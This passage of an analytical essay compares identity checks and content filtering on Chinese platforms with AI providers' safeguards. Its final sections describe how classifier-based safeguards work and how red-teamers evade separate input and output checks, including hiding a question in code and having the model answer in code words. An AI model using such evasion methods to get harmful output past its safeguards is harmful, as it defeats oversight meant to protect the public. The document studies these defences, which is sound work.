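Companies can apply separately, and OpenAI may verify the organisation instead of each employee. The employer decides who may use the access, much as a carrier vouches for its customers. Approval also does not apply automatically to everything a member does. In the programming interface, an owner must switch on Daybreak for each project that will use it, and with Terra, for example, the standard safeguards still apply to any request that does not explicitly specify Daybreak. Requiring these steps limits the damage if someone steals a login or an employee's ordinary work goes wrong, and other designers could easily copy the approach.

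Knowing a person's name doesn't establish what they are doing. A security researcher with a valid passport may still have no permission to test a hospital's network. OpenAI requires members to work only on systems they own or have authority to test, but an ID check cannot confirm that they do, so some filters stay on after approval. Members can still have requests refused, blocked or rerouted to a less capable model.

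### Permission to speak, or access to a risky function

In China, users must verify their identity before they can post online, and their posts still go through the same keyword lists afterward. Anthropic and OpenAI let most people ask most questions without showing an ID. They mostly check identity to enforce their rules on particular accounts, or before giving access to functions that could do unusual harm.

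Verifying only the users who want specialist access, rather than everyone, reduces the harm from wrongful rejections. Suppose a check wrongly rejects 1% of honest applicants. A service that applies it to 100 million users shuts out a million people completely. If the service checks only 100,000 security specialists, it turns away a thousand, who can still use the ordinary product. The narrow check also requires storing far fewer documents. But it leaves the provider with less information about everyone else, so it does little to address anonymous misuse of the ordinary service.

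South Korea's own identity law was a test of whether people behave better when a company knows their names. That effect would need to be large to justify universal checks, because they burden every user.

### Leaks

A provider cannot leak data it never collected. In 2020, hackers extracted the private details of more than 500 million people through Weibo, according to China Media Project. Even leaking just a phone number with an account name is harmful, because it can identify someone whom other users were supposed to know only by a nickname. Sellers on Telegram compile such data and offer it to anyone who wants to expose a stranger.

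The state service would reduce the harm from future leaks of this kind because platforms would hold less personal information, but it can't take back what they already have. Lao made this point in 2024, noting that people had already had to give their information to hundreds of sites and apps.

It also moves the risk to the police ministry, and hackers got into the Shanghai police's database in 2022. Xinhua's *China strengthens privacy protection as infringement cases revealed* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the ministry disclosed ten cases in which criminal networks had harvested and traded personal data, using methods that included hacking and collusion with insiders. Encryption does not stop an employee with permission to look up data from leaking it. A central service probably has better security than the weakest of several hundred companies, but a single breach there could expose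 the personal data and face photos of everyone who has enrolled.

The same trade-off applies to Persona, which holds documents for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic lists encryption and contractual limits among its safeguards, but its help page doesn't specify when Persona deletes an ID or a selfie. If a provider only needs to know that an adult with a genuine passport passed the check on a given day, the safest record is a dated result. If it wants to identify the person later, someone has to keep a name, and how long they keep it matters as much as the encryption.

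### People without the right number or document

Identity checks also turn away people who have done nothing wrong. The measures for the Chinese service list resident identity cards, passports of Chinese citizens settled abroad, several permits for people from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, and permanent residence cards for foreigners. The list is open-ended, but it does not name the ordinary passport of a foreigner on a work visa. Anthropic accepts passports and other photo IDs from most countries, but not mobile driving licences or temporary paper IDs, so someone waiting for a replacement card could fail the check.

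OpenAI refuses Daybreak to anyone whose verification shows they are under 18 and does not offer it in every region. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed check. After a technical fault in verification, the company apologised and removed access from the affected Blue accounts. Their owners had to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval.

Most of the numbers on exclusion come from Ju, who examined how China's rules affect people abroad. In March 2024, Ju tested popular Chinese social apps against 58 countries and found that 75% of the apps required a phone number. For the 33 apps that let users exchange information, the local app store did not offer the app, the sign-up form did not accept the country's phone numbers, or both, in 664 of 1,914 combinations of app and country (35%). The international version of Weibo accepted numbers from only 29 countries.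 These barriers cut some emigrants off from the apps their relatives use, and many of the usual alternatives do not work inside China.

Ju estimates that the barriers prevented 14.1 million downloads. The estimate is based on yearly downloads in 2017, when the Cybersecurity Law took effect, and in 2023. Downloads of apps in which Ju found a barrier fell by 82%, which Ju reports as a drop of 23.5 million. Downloads of apps without barriers also fell, by 40%, so something else was making Chinese apps less popular. Ju therefore reduced the 23.5 million drop by 40% to get 14.1 million.

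The arithmetic has problems, but the answer is still roughly right. The report's own totals are 32 million downloads in 2017 and 5.7 million in 2023, a drop of 26.3 million. The 40% should come off the 2017 total, because the aim is to estimate how many downloads the affected apps would have had in 2023 if they had declined like the others. That gives 32 million × 0.6, or 19.2 million. They had 5.7 million, so the shortfall is 13.5 million for 2023 alone, not the total since 2017.

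It is harder to say how much of the decline phone checks caused. Downloads of apps that faced both barriers fell from 27.8 million to 484,000. Subtracting these from the totals shows that downloads of apps with only one barrier rose slightly, from about 4.2 million to 5.2 million. Judging by Ju's projections for 2024, nearly all of those downloads were of apps with only the phone-number barrier. The whole decline therefore happened where the app was also missing from the store, which prevents downloads by itself. Registration rules may have led to some of the removals; according to Ju, Kuaishou pulled its app from stores because of the administrative burden. But companies also replace their Chinese apps with separate versions for foreign markets, as ByteDance did with TikTok, and Ju counted barriers only for the original Chinese versions. The estimate is good evidence that people abroad lost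 access to Chinese apps, but it only weakly supports the claim that phone checks alone prevented 14 million downloads.

The download figures also don't show how many people installed an app and then failed to register. In a survey of 65 dissidents, activists and others at particular risk, 43% had encountered a sign-up form that did not accept their country's numbers, and 49% had been asked for identity documents. When faced with barriers, 29% said they usually kept a separate phone for Chinese apps, and nearly a fifth said they usually deleted the app. The sample is small and unusual, but the respondents have strong reasons to avoid giving their names.

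A second way to qualify would help some people who fail the first. Some Chinese apps let existing users vouch for a new one, which works for people who have friends on the platform and are willing to reveal them. An employer or a university could vouch for a researcher whose documents a contractor can't read. Each extra route gives impostors another way in, so it makes sense to offer more routes for ordinary functions than for something like GPT-6 Cyber.

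## Whether identified users behave differently

A fall in abusive comments after real-name registration has several possible causes, so it doesn't prove supporters' claim that people write less abuse when someone can trace them. The same people may have become more polite. They may have stopped discussing sensitive subjects, including lawful complaints about officials or companies. Or they may have left and be just as rude elsewhere. A regulator who only counts abusive comments would report success in every case, but only greater politeness is a good reason to check everyone's identity.

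### South Korea's identity law

South Korea required identity checks on election forums from 2005. In July 2007, after a series of celebrity suicides that many people blamed on malicious comments, the government extended the checks to all websites with more than 300,000 visitors a day (Lee, 2012, *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*). In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000, which raised the number of sites covered from 37 to 153. Users proved their identity with their national registration number and could then post under a nickname, as in China. Online libel carried up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won (about $20,000).

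Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (2012), collected posts from a political forum where people used nicknames. They compared the weeks before and after the 2007 law with the same weeks in 2006, and counted posts that contained any of 34 swear words.

| Nickname forum | 2006, no law | 2007, law takes effect in July |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with swear words, 60 days before and after | 5.95%, then 6.68% | 5.16%, then 3.71% |
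| People who had sworn and did so again the next month | 30% of 378 | 32% of 199 |
| Users who posted again the next month | 37% of 1,509 | 31% of 2,545 |

Compared with the previous year's trend, the law seems to have cut the share of posts with swearing by about two percentage points. But people who had sworn before the law were no less likely to swear again. The number of returning users clearly fell, so the forum may have become politer mainly because different people were using it, although a moderate change in behaviour could go undetected in a group of only 199 people.

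Cho and Kim also got conflicting results on which users changed. In the forum's totals, the improvement was largest among the heaviest posters, but when they followed individuals, light users swore less and heavy users swore more. On a newspaper forum that already displayed real names, swearing barely changed (4.66% before the law and 4.71% after).

The law also required nothing new of existing subscribers to most large Korean sites, because those sites already verified people at sign-up. Any effect on these subscribers must have come from the publicity or the threat of prosecution.

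Other Korean studies are less favourable. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of the Real-Name System on Internet Bulletin Boards* (Woo, Na and Choi, 2010) found that posts and participants fell and people deleted more of what they had written, but slander and swearing did not decline. The study covered only ten days on each side of the change. Poynter (2012), a journalism institute, relays a report that the Korean communications regulator's own study found a 0.9% fall in malicious comments. Some abusive commenters moved to foreign news sites, which were exempt, according to Infopackets' *'Real Name Only' Policy Killed in South Korea*.

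*The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (Cho and Kwon, 2015) found more abuse on sites that checked identities. It examined 13,219 political comments on 26 news sites before the April 2012 election, when the law was nearing its end and only five of the sites still enforced it. Swearing or name-calling appeared in 18.1% of comments on those five sites and 11.5% on the others. The gap was still about 6 points among commenters matched by how much they wrote. But sites chose whether to keep checking, and just 71 people wrote almost half of the comments on the sites that did. The study is therefore weak evidence that verification causes abuse, but if verification strongly deterred abuse, the sites that checked identities should have had less of it.

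People who logged in through a social network account, which linked their comments to their profile, were rude less often (10.7% of comments against 17.0%). They had chosen to show their profiles, so they may have been more polite to begin with. Still, the result suggests that commenters care more about what acquaintances can see than about what a website has on file.

The identity records also attracted hackers, who in July 2011 stole the personal data of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. South Korea had about 50 million people. Large sites were already collecting such records before 2007, but the law made it harder for them to stop.

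The regulator announced in December 2011 that it would repeal the law. On 23 August 2012, before it had done so, all eight judges of the Constitutional Court struck the law down. They held that it discouraged people from voicing dissent for fear of punishment. According to Cho and Kwon, the court also thought the law did little for the public now that so much discussion had moved to social networks and mobile messaging. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2021* (2021) reports that South Korea has since dropped the separate requirement for comments during election periods. The court has not rejected every identity check, though. In another case, recorded in the legal database CYRILLA, it reasoned that checks on public institutions' message boards strengthen accountability and discourage verbal abuse.

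### Weibo after the 2012 deadline

*Assessing Censorship on Microblogs in China* (Fu, Chan and Chau, 2013) tracked 166,725 popular Weibo users who had posted in the 99 days before the site's real-name registration deadline of 16 March 2012. In the 99 days after it, 57,155 of them (34%) posted nothing. Some users fall silent in any three months, and the study had no normal rate for comparison, so the figure doesn't show how many stopped because of the deadline. Total posts dipped for about a month and then recovered, and the dip was not statistically significant.

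The comparison by region is more informative. The odds of falling silent were about 2.1 times as high for users who gave a mainland location as for users who claimed to be from Hong Kong, Taiwan, Macao or elsewhere, whom the rule did not cover. But the politician Bo Xilai lost his post on 15 March, one day before the deadline, and censorship of the scandal could also have driven mainland users away.

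Fu and colleagues then paired 3,000 silent users with 3,000 similar users who kept posting, and compared their posts from before the deadline. The terms that best distinguished the silent users included "two meetings" (China's annual political sessions in March), which was 5.7 times as common in their posts, and the name of Wang Lijun, a central figure in the Bo scandal. The researchers suspected that registration had silenced some people who wrote about politics.

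However, the word list also contains Valentine's Day, Women's Day and White Day, a romantic holiday on 14 March, and White Day had a slightly higher ratio than the two meetings. All of these fall in the weeks before the deadline, so people who were briefly active in February and March and then lost interest would have produced a similar list. The study is therefore suggestive evidence of less political speech, and it did not measure abuse. It also could not rule out that some users had opened new accounts, and its findings are preliminary.

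### Two answers from the stock forums

The best evidence in favour of verification comes from *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media*, which Tianyu Zhang presented in Hong Kong. China's two most popular investment forums began verifying users at different times after the Cybersecurity Law, so one could be compared with the other. Information quality improved on the forum that verified its users, mainly because very active users stayed and posted more prudently. There was no sign that self-censorship had lowered quality among other users. The abstract describes the improvement as significant but doesn't give its size.

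Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Social Media Anonymity*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They examined posts about 1,477 companies on Guba, a large stock forum, from 2010 to 2019, and treated the account-name rules of March 2015 as the end of anonymity. The rules applied to every forum, so the researchers compared companies that users had discussed a lot in 2014 with those they had discussed less.

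For each additional standard deviation of discussion about a company in 2014, the number of posts about it fell by about 11% after the rules, and its market value relative to its assets fell by about 5%. (The paper gives 12.9% for posts, apparently because it drops a minus sign when converting the coefficient.) Negative posts fell more than positive ones. Before the rules, a high share of negative posts predicted bad earnings. Afterwards this relationship was 78% weaker, while positive posts predicted good earnings about as well as before. Newspaper coverage of the same companies did not change.

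Some of the fall in posts may have been unrelated to registration, because companies that drew unusually many posts in 2014 would probably have returned to normal anyway. That is a less likely explanation for the lost warning signal. People also had reason to be careful. In 2017 a doctor, Tan Qindong, questioned online whether a listed company's medicinal liquor was toxic. According to Gao and colleagues, police used his registered identity to arrest him in January 2018 and held him for more than three months.

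The two studies may disagree about when users lost their anonymity. Gao and colleagues call Guba the most popular stock forum in China, so it is presumably one of the two forums in Zhang's study. That study dates verification to after the Cybersecurity Law was adopted in late 2016. Perhaps enforcement came in stages. Both results could also be right. If active users stop posting both rumours and unwelcome facts, a researcher could record better quality or less information, depending on what they measure.

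### Showing locations and names to other users

China's public display of users' locations and names shows how people react when other users, not just the company and the state, can learn something about who they are.

On 28 April 2022, Weibo began to label every post and comment with the user's province, or with the country for users outside China. Yang and Xu (2025), in *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions*, had already been recording comments under 165 government and media accounts every five minutes, so they captured many before censors deleted them. Overseas comments on international posts rose from 0.41 to 0.78 per post before returning to normal, although officials had hoped the labels would discourage hostile users abroad.

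The users who withdrew were Chinese people commenting on posts about provinces other than their own. Their comments fell from 6.10 to 0.42 per post and stayed low. The share of critical comments on these posts also fell, while replies that insulted people's home regions increased sharply.

Yang and Xu conclude that users feared each other more than the state. Residents of a province have the most to fear from its officials, yet they soon resumed commenting on it. Users also kept commenting on national and international affairs. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how quickly residents came back, because their comments initially fell by 92%, almost as much as outsiders' (93%). The data also end on 9 May, less than two weeks after the change.

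Fear of officials may still matter in some places. *Location, Location, Reaction* (Li, Xu and Guo, 2026) analysed more than 160,000 Weibo comments from before and after the same change. Negative sentiment fell under government accounts but rose under other accounts.

Identification can also help abusers. Participants in *When Privacy Becomes a Weapon* (2026), a study of doxxing (publishing someone's private details to expose them to harassment), said real-name registration and location displays both made doxxing easier. Registration, for example, links a person's accounts on different platforms to one phone number.

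In October 2023 Weibo told users with more than a million followers to display their real names by the end of the month, and those with more than 500,000 to do so by the end of the year, according to South China Morning Post's *Crackdown on anonymous Chinese social media accounts heightens concerns over privacy*. Rest of World reported that, in response, a science blogger removed followers to stay under the limit and a rapper deleted his accounts. Influencers were reportedly more worried about scrutiny from other users than about the government, which already had their names (Techdirt's *Main Chinese Social Media Platforms Now Require Top Influencers To Display Their* summarises the reporting). These individual cases don't show whether the remaining influencers behaved better.

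### A chat with no audience

Nobody else normally reads a private AI chat, so it lacks much of what changed behaviour on Weibo. Other users cannot insult someone's home province or judge them by their profile. But the provider keeps a log, and in China the police can obtain it. Someone who steals it may learn things the user would never have posted.

None of these researchers studied AI chats, so their work provides no direct evidence of how identification or monitoring changes what people ask. The effect could be weaker than on a forum, because a chat feels private and people forget that it is logged, or stronger, because people ask chatbots about sensitive matters such as symptoms, debts and wrongdoing at work. For example, a woman who would complain about her hospital under a nickname might hesitate to describe her own illness to a service that has her ID number.

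Leaving could also be easier for AI users than it was for Korean commenters, who had to find a foreign website. Someone who wants help with a computer break-in can download an open-weight model and run it without an account. The provider would then see fewer prohibited requests, even if the number of attempted break-ins stayed the same. A person with an embarrassing but lawful question may not ask it, and the provider's figures would not show that either.

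A provider that plans to introduce identity checks could measure these effects by randomly choosing which accounts to check first. It could then compare users who were asked to verify with those not yet asked, counting prohibited requests, lawful questions about sensitive subjects and the share of users who stop using the service. The first group should include users who refused to verify, or the provider will mistake departures for better behaviour. No such comparison is available in China, because every chatbot provider there has to verify its users. Anthropic checks only some users, but it selects them partly by which capabilities they want, so they would probably differ from other users even without the check.

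### Mistakes that nobody intended

Deterrence works on people who can foresee a penalty and choose to act differently, but many harmful AI outputs do not come from such a choice. Suppose the woman in Chengdu asks a chatbot to draft her complaint, and it invents a criminal conviction for her surgeon. She didn't ask for a false accusation and may not notice it. Knowing her name does not make the model's next draft more accurate.

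The possible benefit therefore depends on how much of the harm is intentional. If users deliberately seek a share *s* of harmful outputs, and identification deters a fraction *d* of those attempts, harmful outputs fall by *s* × *d*. With made-up values of 20% for *s* and 30% for *d*, the reduction is 6%. Even perfect deterrence would prevent only 20% in this example, and preventing the rest would require better training, testing or filters.

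One objection is that identified users might check a model's work more carefully, as active users on the stock forum became more prudent. That could help with the complaint, which a person reads before sending, but it would help much less when an AI agent sends the message itself. Who should answer for an agent's actions is a separate question.

Penalties can still reduce unintended errors if they fall on the provider, because the provider can fix the model, while users control only what they enter. China's generative AI measures do place penalties on the provider.

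## Building the filter and deciding where it sits

A provider that is penalized for what it fails to block has to turn vague legal categories into a keyword list or a classifier. It also has to decide whether the filter runs on the user's phone, on the company's servers or inside the model. Chinese platforms have been making these choices for about two decades, and researchers have reverse-engineered enough of their apps to show how.

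### Where keyword lists come from

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, has compared the lists of banned words used in Chinese chat programs, video apps and games, and has found little overlap between companies. This suggests that the government does not send every company the same list.

Games offered the best test, because there are many of them and some store their keyword lists inside the app. *Measuring Decentralization of Chinese Keyword Censorship via Mobile Games* (Knockel, Ruan and Crete-Nishihata, 2017) extracted and compared 132 lists from 113 games. If city officials supplied the words, games from the same city should have similar lists, but the correlation was about zero. Games of the same genre were no more alike. Lists did tend to be similar when games shared a publisher or developer, and this held in a second sample of 167 lists, with correlations of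 0.21 and 0.23. These correlations are modest, so most of the variation has some other cause. But the only rival explanation that showed an effect in the first sample, the date regulators approved the game, showed none in the second.

Citizen Lab's *Keyword Censorship in Chinese Mobile Games* (2017) reports that game companies must submit their keyword lists to regulators, so officials can see the words even though they didn't choose them.

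Individual programmers add keyword lists to their software too. Knockel, Crete-Nishihata and Ruan (2018), in *The effect of information controls on developers in China*, found more than 1,000 lists, with over 200,000 different keywords, in publicly shared code. These lists also overlapped very little. Many had more than 1,000 entries, and Citizen Lab's *An analysis of censorship in Chinese open source projects* (2018) calls it unlikely that individual developers compiled them alone.

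Copying explains at least some of them. Knockel, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues examined four video apps in 2015 in *Every Rose Has Its Thorn*. The list in one of them, GuaGua, matched a list from around 2004 in an older chat program except for one added keyword. GuaGua's founders had worked on that program. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) describes such copying as common, because companies don't want to pay for a list of their own and programmers take old ones with them to new jobs. So when researchers write that a company "decides" what to censor, a programmer may just have pasted in an old file. Some entries are hard to explain at all, such as the phrase "Baby Mama Drama", which one chat program blocked.

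Comparing exact words also understates how much companies agree, because two companies can censor the same leader but share no keywords if they list different nicknames for him. All four video apps blocked terms about Falun Gong (a banned spiritual movement), sex and Communist Party officials.

Blocklists may be more uniform now. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell ready-made censorship systems to smaller firms, according to StratNews Global's account of *The Party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian think tank ASPI. A firm that buys one of these systems also adopts the seller's guesses about what regulators will punish.

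### How the categories grow

The official categories have multiplied. Rules from 1997 listed nine kinds of prohibited content. A 2019 standard for short videos listed 21, and the CAC's 2020 rules listed 20 "illegal" or "negative" kinds. The 2019 standard covers only one kind of platform, so the counts aren't strictly comparable, but the newer documents go further, for example by banning harm to the image of revolutionary leaders. Citizen Lab found that the government's annual clean-up campaigns broadened too, from concentrating on pornography at first to also covering "historical nihilism" by 2021 and fortune-telling in 2022.

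Keyword lists change much faster, often in response to the news. Between February and May 2015, the video app YY updated its main list 21 times, mostly because of online scams. On 23 April it added the names of Chinese Christian songs to another list, perhaps because of a dispute over church demolitions, and removed them a week later. Companies can also update their lists before an expected event, as YY did just before the 30th anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre, according to Citizen Lab.

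Companies also add words for their own reasons. In February 2015 YY blocked a link to a competitor, bobo.com. Citizen Lab's *Harmonized Histories?* (2016), a study of three livestreaming apps, attributes such entries to business interests rather than government pressure. A company that already has a filter for legal reasons can use it against a rival with almost no extra work.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* lists four categories that can stop a request to Claude Opus 5 or Opus 5.5. In some cases the request falls back to a less capable model instead of being blocked.

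| Category | Example | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Writing code that exploits a flaw | May fall back to Opus 4.8 | May fall back to Opus 4.8 |
| Biology | Dual-use questions in virology or toxicology | No fallback; similar safeguards to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Development of frontier language models | Low-level code for certain AI chips | Not covered | Falls back to Opus 5 |
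| Distillation (copying a model by training another on its output) | Asking for the model's full internal reasoning | Blocked | Blocked |

This list grows as the models become more capable, not in response to the news. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 a stricter biology filter because the model is better at biology than Opus 5.

The first two categories protect the public. The distillation filter mainly protects Anthropic's product, although a copied model might also lack the original's safeguards. The category for frontier language models serves both purposes. When Anthropic introduced it with Claude Fable 5, in a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the company wrote that recent models can speed up their own development, which is a safety concern, and that using Claude to build competing models breaks its terms of service. Anthropic's justification is better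 than the one YY had for blocking bobo.com. Still, a designer would do well to label commercial rules as commercial, because users and regulators have less reason to accept overblocking that only protects the company.

### Words that must appear together

A filter that matches single words blocks too much. Suppose a platform wants to suppress mocking animations of Xi Jinping. Blocking "gif" would stop millions of harmless messages, and blocking his name would stop state news. WeChat, China's most popular chat app, therefore uses keyword combinations, which trigger only if every part appears in the message, in any order. The combination "Xi + Jinping + gif" blocks "Xi Jinping gif" and "gif of Xi Jinping" but not "Xi gif". A filter that required the words to appear in sequence would let "gif of Xi Jinping" through.

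Researchers can work out exactly which combination of words triggers a block. They start with a blocked text, remove half of it and test whether the rest is still blocked. Their software repeats this with smaller and smaller pieces until it has found every word in the combination. In 2023, Citizen Lab used this method to find more than 60,000 rules on eight search services accessible in China.

Some of those rules limit what a search returns instead of blocking it. For certain queries, Baidu, Sogou and Microsoft Bing showed only results from approved sources, such as government sites and state media, while Weibo and Douyin showed only results from verified accounts. This resembles a fallback because the user still gets something, but Anthropic displays a notice when it switches models. A person searching Baidu sees a normal page of results and may never suspect that other results exist.

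Citizen Lab wrote in 2023 that it had not seen platforms use machine learning for political censorship in real time. It suggested that such a system would need few false positives and a detailed, daily understanding of what had become sensitive. A commentary from Carnegie Endowment (2026), however, describes WeChat, Weibo and Douyin scanning text, photos and video in real time with machine learning and sentiment analysis. ASPI also reports that the Communist Party uses large language models to automate censorship. The technology has clearly advanced, but I don't expect keyword lists to disappear. An employee can take a minute to add the name of an official arrested that morning, whereas a classifier may need new examples before it can detect that the name is sensitive.

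### How WeChat checks a picture

Filtering pictures takes more than a keyword list. Citizen Lab's *(Can't) Picture This* (2018) found that WeChat used two methods on Moments, the part of the app where people post pictures for their friends. Text recognition extracted any writing from a picture and compared it with a keyword list. Visual similarity compared the whole picture with a set of banned images and could still match a slightly altered copy. Both methods took time, so a banned picture typically stayed visible to others for 5 to 30 seconds before it disappeared.

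That delay is a bigger problem in a chat, where the recipient may see a picture as soon as it arrives. In *(Can't) Picture This 2*, Knockel and Xiong (2019) worked out how WeChat handled this delay in chats. Suppose the woman in Chengdu photographs a protest banner outside her hospital and sends it to a group.

1. WeChat's server calculates a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that takes almost no time to compute. Any change to the file produces a completely different hash.
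2. The server looks for the hash in an index of files already known to be banned. If it is there, the server doesn't deliver the picture.
3. If the hash is not in the index, the server delivers the picture and puts a copy in a queue for the slow checks.
4. If text recognition or visual similarity identifies the picture as banned, the system adds its hash to the index.
5. When anyone sends the same file to a group again, the server blocks it immediately.

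Knockel and Xiong confirmed this by changing hidden data in a banned image file, which altered its hash but not its appearance. The new file arrived the first time they sent it, but not when they sent it again seconds later.

WeChat kept separate indexes for group chats and one-to-one chats, and it was stricter with larger audiences. Of 111 images still banned somewhere on WeChat, the system blocked 109 in group chats but only 36 in one-to-one chats.

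The design also misled the researchers for a while. In earlier tests they had sent many images only once, so they mistook WeChat's slow first pass for a lack of filtering. Their tests had also added files to the index. Anyone auditing a filter like this should send each item at least twice, some time apart.

WeChat's method is fast, but it misses every new file once. That matters little when the aim is to stop a picture from spreading to millions of people, but it works badly for a chatbot that might explain how to make a nerve agent, because one recipient is enough to cause harm. The fast index would also catch very little, since a chatbot rarely writes the same long answer twice. An AI provider therefore needs a check that can assess new text before the user has read much of it.

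### On the phone or on the server

A filter on the user's device takes few resources to run and can stop a message before it leaves the device. YY worked this way in 2015, using three keyword lists that the app downloaded. The app produced a warning for words on the list about scams, replaced words on the "Normal" list with asterisks, and silently dropped any message containing an entry from the "High" list, which had more than 13,000 entries.

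The last two lists also triggered surveillance. The app sent YY a report with the sender's and recipient's account numbers, the keyword and the full message. With each account tied to a registered phone number, a match could lead to a named person even though nobody had received the message.

The disadvantage for the company is that the list is stored on every user's device. Another app, Sina Show, encrypted its list, but the app needed the key to read it, and the researchers extracted both the key and the list. Three other video apps that Knockel and colleagues studied ran their filters on the server, where outsiders can only probe them with test messages. Chinese rules still require a filter on the device for AI models that run locally, as described earlier.

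A server filter can also apply different rules to different users. WeChat hid banned images only from accounts registered with mainland Chinese phone numbers. A user with a Canadian number could send a banned image and see it in the chat, while a friend in China received nothing. The phone number, collected to verify identity, also determined which filter applied. Anthropic does something milder when it considers "account trust signals" to reduce wrongly blocked requests.

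### Reading the question and the answer together

A chatbot provider can run its filter on the user's question, on the model's answer or on both. An input classifier can stop a request before the model uses any computing power on it. Most chatbots display answers as they write them, so an output classifier has to keep re-scoring the unfinished answer and stop it partway through if the score is too high.

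Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025, did both. The company writes a "constitution" of rules about permitted and prohibited content, then trains classifiers on artificial examples based on it. The constitution is the closest equivalent to a keyword list. The 2025 system concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

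*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a weakness in checking inputs and outputs separately. A user could make the input look harmless by scattering a prohibited question through a long piece of code, or make the output look harmless by having the model answer in agreed code words. The new design uses an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the question. For example, a recipe for "winter's breath" may look like a poem on its own, but a reader who has also seen the riddle in the question can tell that it describes making hydrochloric acid.

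This was safer but used 50% more computing power, because a larger model had to read every answer. The researchers reduced this by having a small classifier check everything and pass anything suspicious to a larger one. The small classifier can raise many false alarms, because each one uses only a little more computing power and doesn't block the user. In their first version, about 10% of traffic went to the second stage. The system used 5.4 times less computing power than the exchange classifier, but a factor of three came from an updated second-stage model and more efficient software, so the two-stage design itself saved less than a factor of two.

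The final version replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. At each step as Claude writes, it computes large sets of numbers called activations, which contain information about what it is writing. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of harm: *p* = σ(*W*·*ψ* + *b*), where *ψ* stands for the activations, *W* and *b* are learned, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe needs almost no extra computation. In an example based on Google's open Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

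Two adjustments in training made the probe more reliable. The researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word could not block an answer. They also gave the most weight to the tokens it scored as most likely to be harmful. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, so an answer that starts with ordinary chemistry and ends with weapon instructions counts as harmful from the first word. Standard training would therefore lead the probe to flag ordinary chemistry. The new weighting let it score the harmless opening as harmless.

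If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores (55% probe, 45% classifier). Anthropic tested this version on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, or roughly one in 110 of the exchanges the probe escalated.

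| System | Computing cost compared with separate classifiers | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, small and large classifier | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

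Most of the drop in refusal rate that the paper reports, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%, didn't come from the new design. Anthropic's rebuilt version of the old design, in the first row, already refused only 0.073% of requests. The final system refused slightly more often than the two before it. These figures count every refused request, whether or not the refusal was right.

The saving in computing power is much clearer. The final system needs about a twenty-ninth of the computing power of the rebuilt old design. If that design added roughly 23% to the computing power needed to run the model, as the 2025 system did, the new one adds less than 1%. Providers can no longer easily argue that checking every answer is too expensive. Separate classifiers may become faster too. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, estimate that a small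 filtering model on their company's planned chip could return a verdict within a millisecond, though nobody has manufactured the chip yet.

The evidence on safety is weaker than the table suggests, because serious vulnerabilities were rare. A serious vulnerability was an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers, two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, and one in 198,000 against the final system. Even if the separate classifiers and the exchange classifier were equally safe, testers would find two or fewer in 226,000 attempts about a quarter of the time. All three newer systems did better than the old one, but the differences among them could easily be chance.

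For most of these tests, Anthropic set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations, then measured how many attacks got through. It tried to minimise misses within that limit on refusals. A Chinese platform has the opposite incentive because it risks fines for misses but not for overblocking, so the same classifier would behave very differently there.

### Outer filters and trained suppression

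All of these classifiers can block an answer the model would otherwise give. A provider can also train the model not to give that answer, which may leave nothing for a filter to catch.

An outer filter and suppression in the model itself are hard to tell apart from a chat window, but DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. If DeepSeek's app withholds an answer that a downloaded copy gives, the outer filter is responsible, but if the copy withholds it too, the suppression is in the weights. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a study called *R1dacted* found censorship in R1's weights, not just in DeepSeek's online service. Running R1 at home therefore removes the outer filter but not all of the censorship.

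The same comparison could help explain changes over time. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) cites a researcher at China Media Project who saw signs that R1's answers about South China Sea territorial disputes had become more restricted within four months. An ordinary user of the online service couldn't tell whether DeepSeek had retrained the model or adjusted a filter.

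A model trained to suppress information may also do so without refusing to answer. Yang and colleagues showed politically sensitive images to nine models with published weights, seven of them Chinese, and also asked some questions in text alone. They counted refusals separately from answers that promoted the Chinese government's version of events, such as describing the 1989 "Tank Man" photograph as a military parade. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell and answers promoting the government's version became more common. Asking in Chinese instead of English roughly tripled the odds of such an answer.

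The newer Qwen models were also larger, and the last had a different architecture, so the study can't show that Alibaba intended the change or which part of training caused it. Whatever the cause, a slanted answer is worse for the user than a refusal in one respect, because someone who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere. Slant is also harder to audit, since a provider can count how often its filter blocks something but has no such count for a slant it trained into the model.

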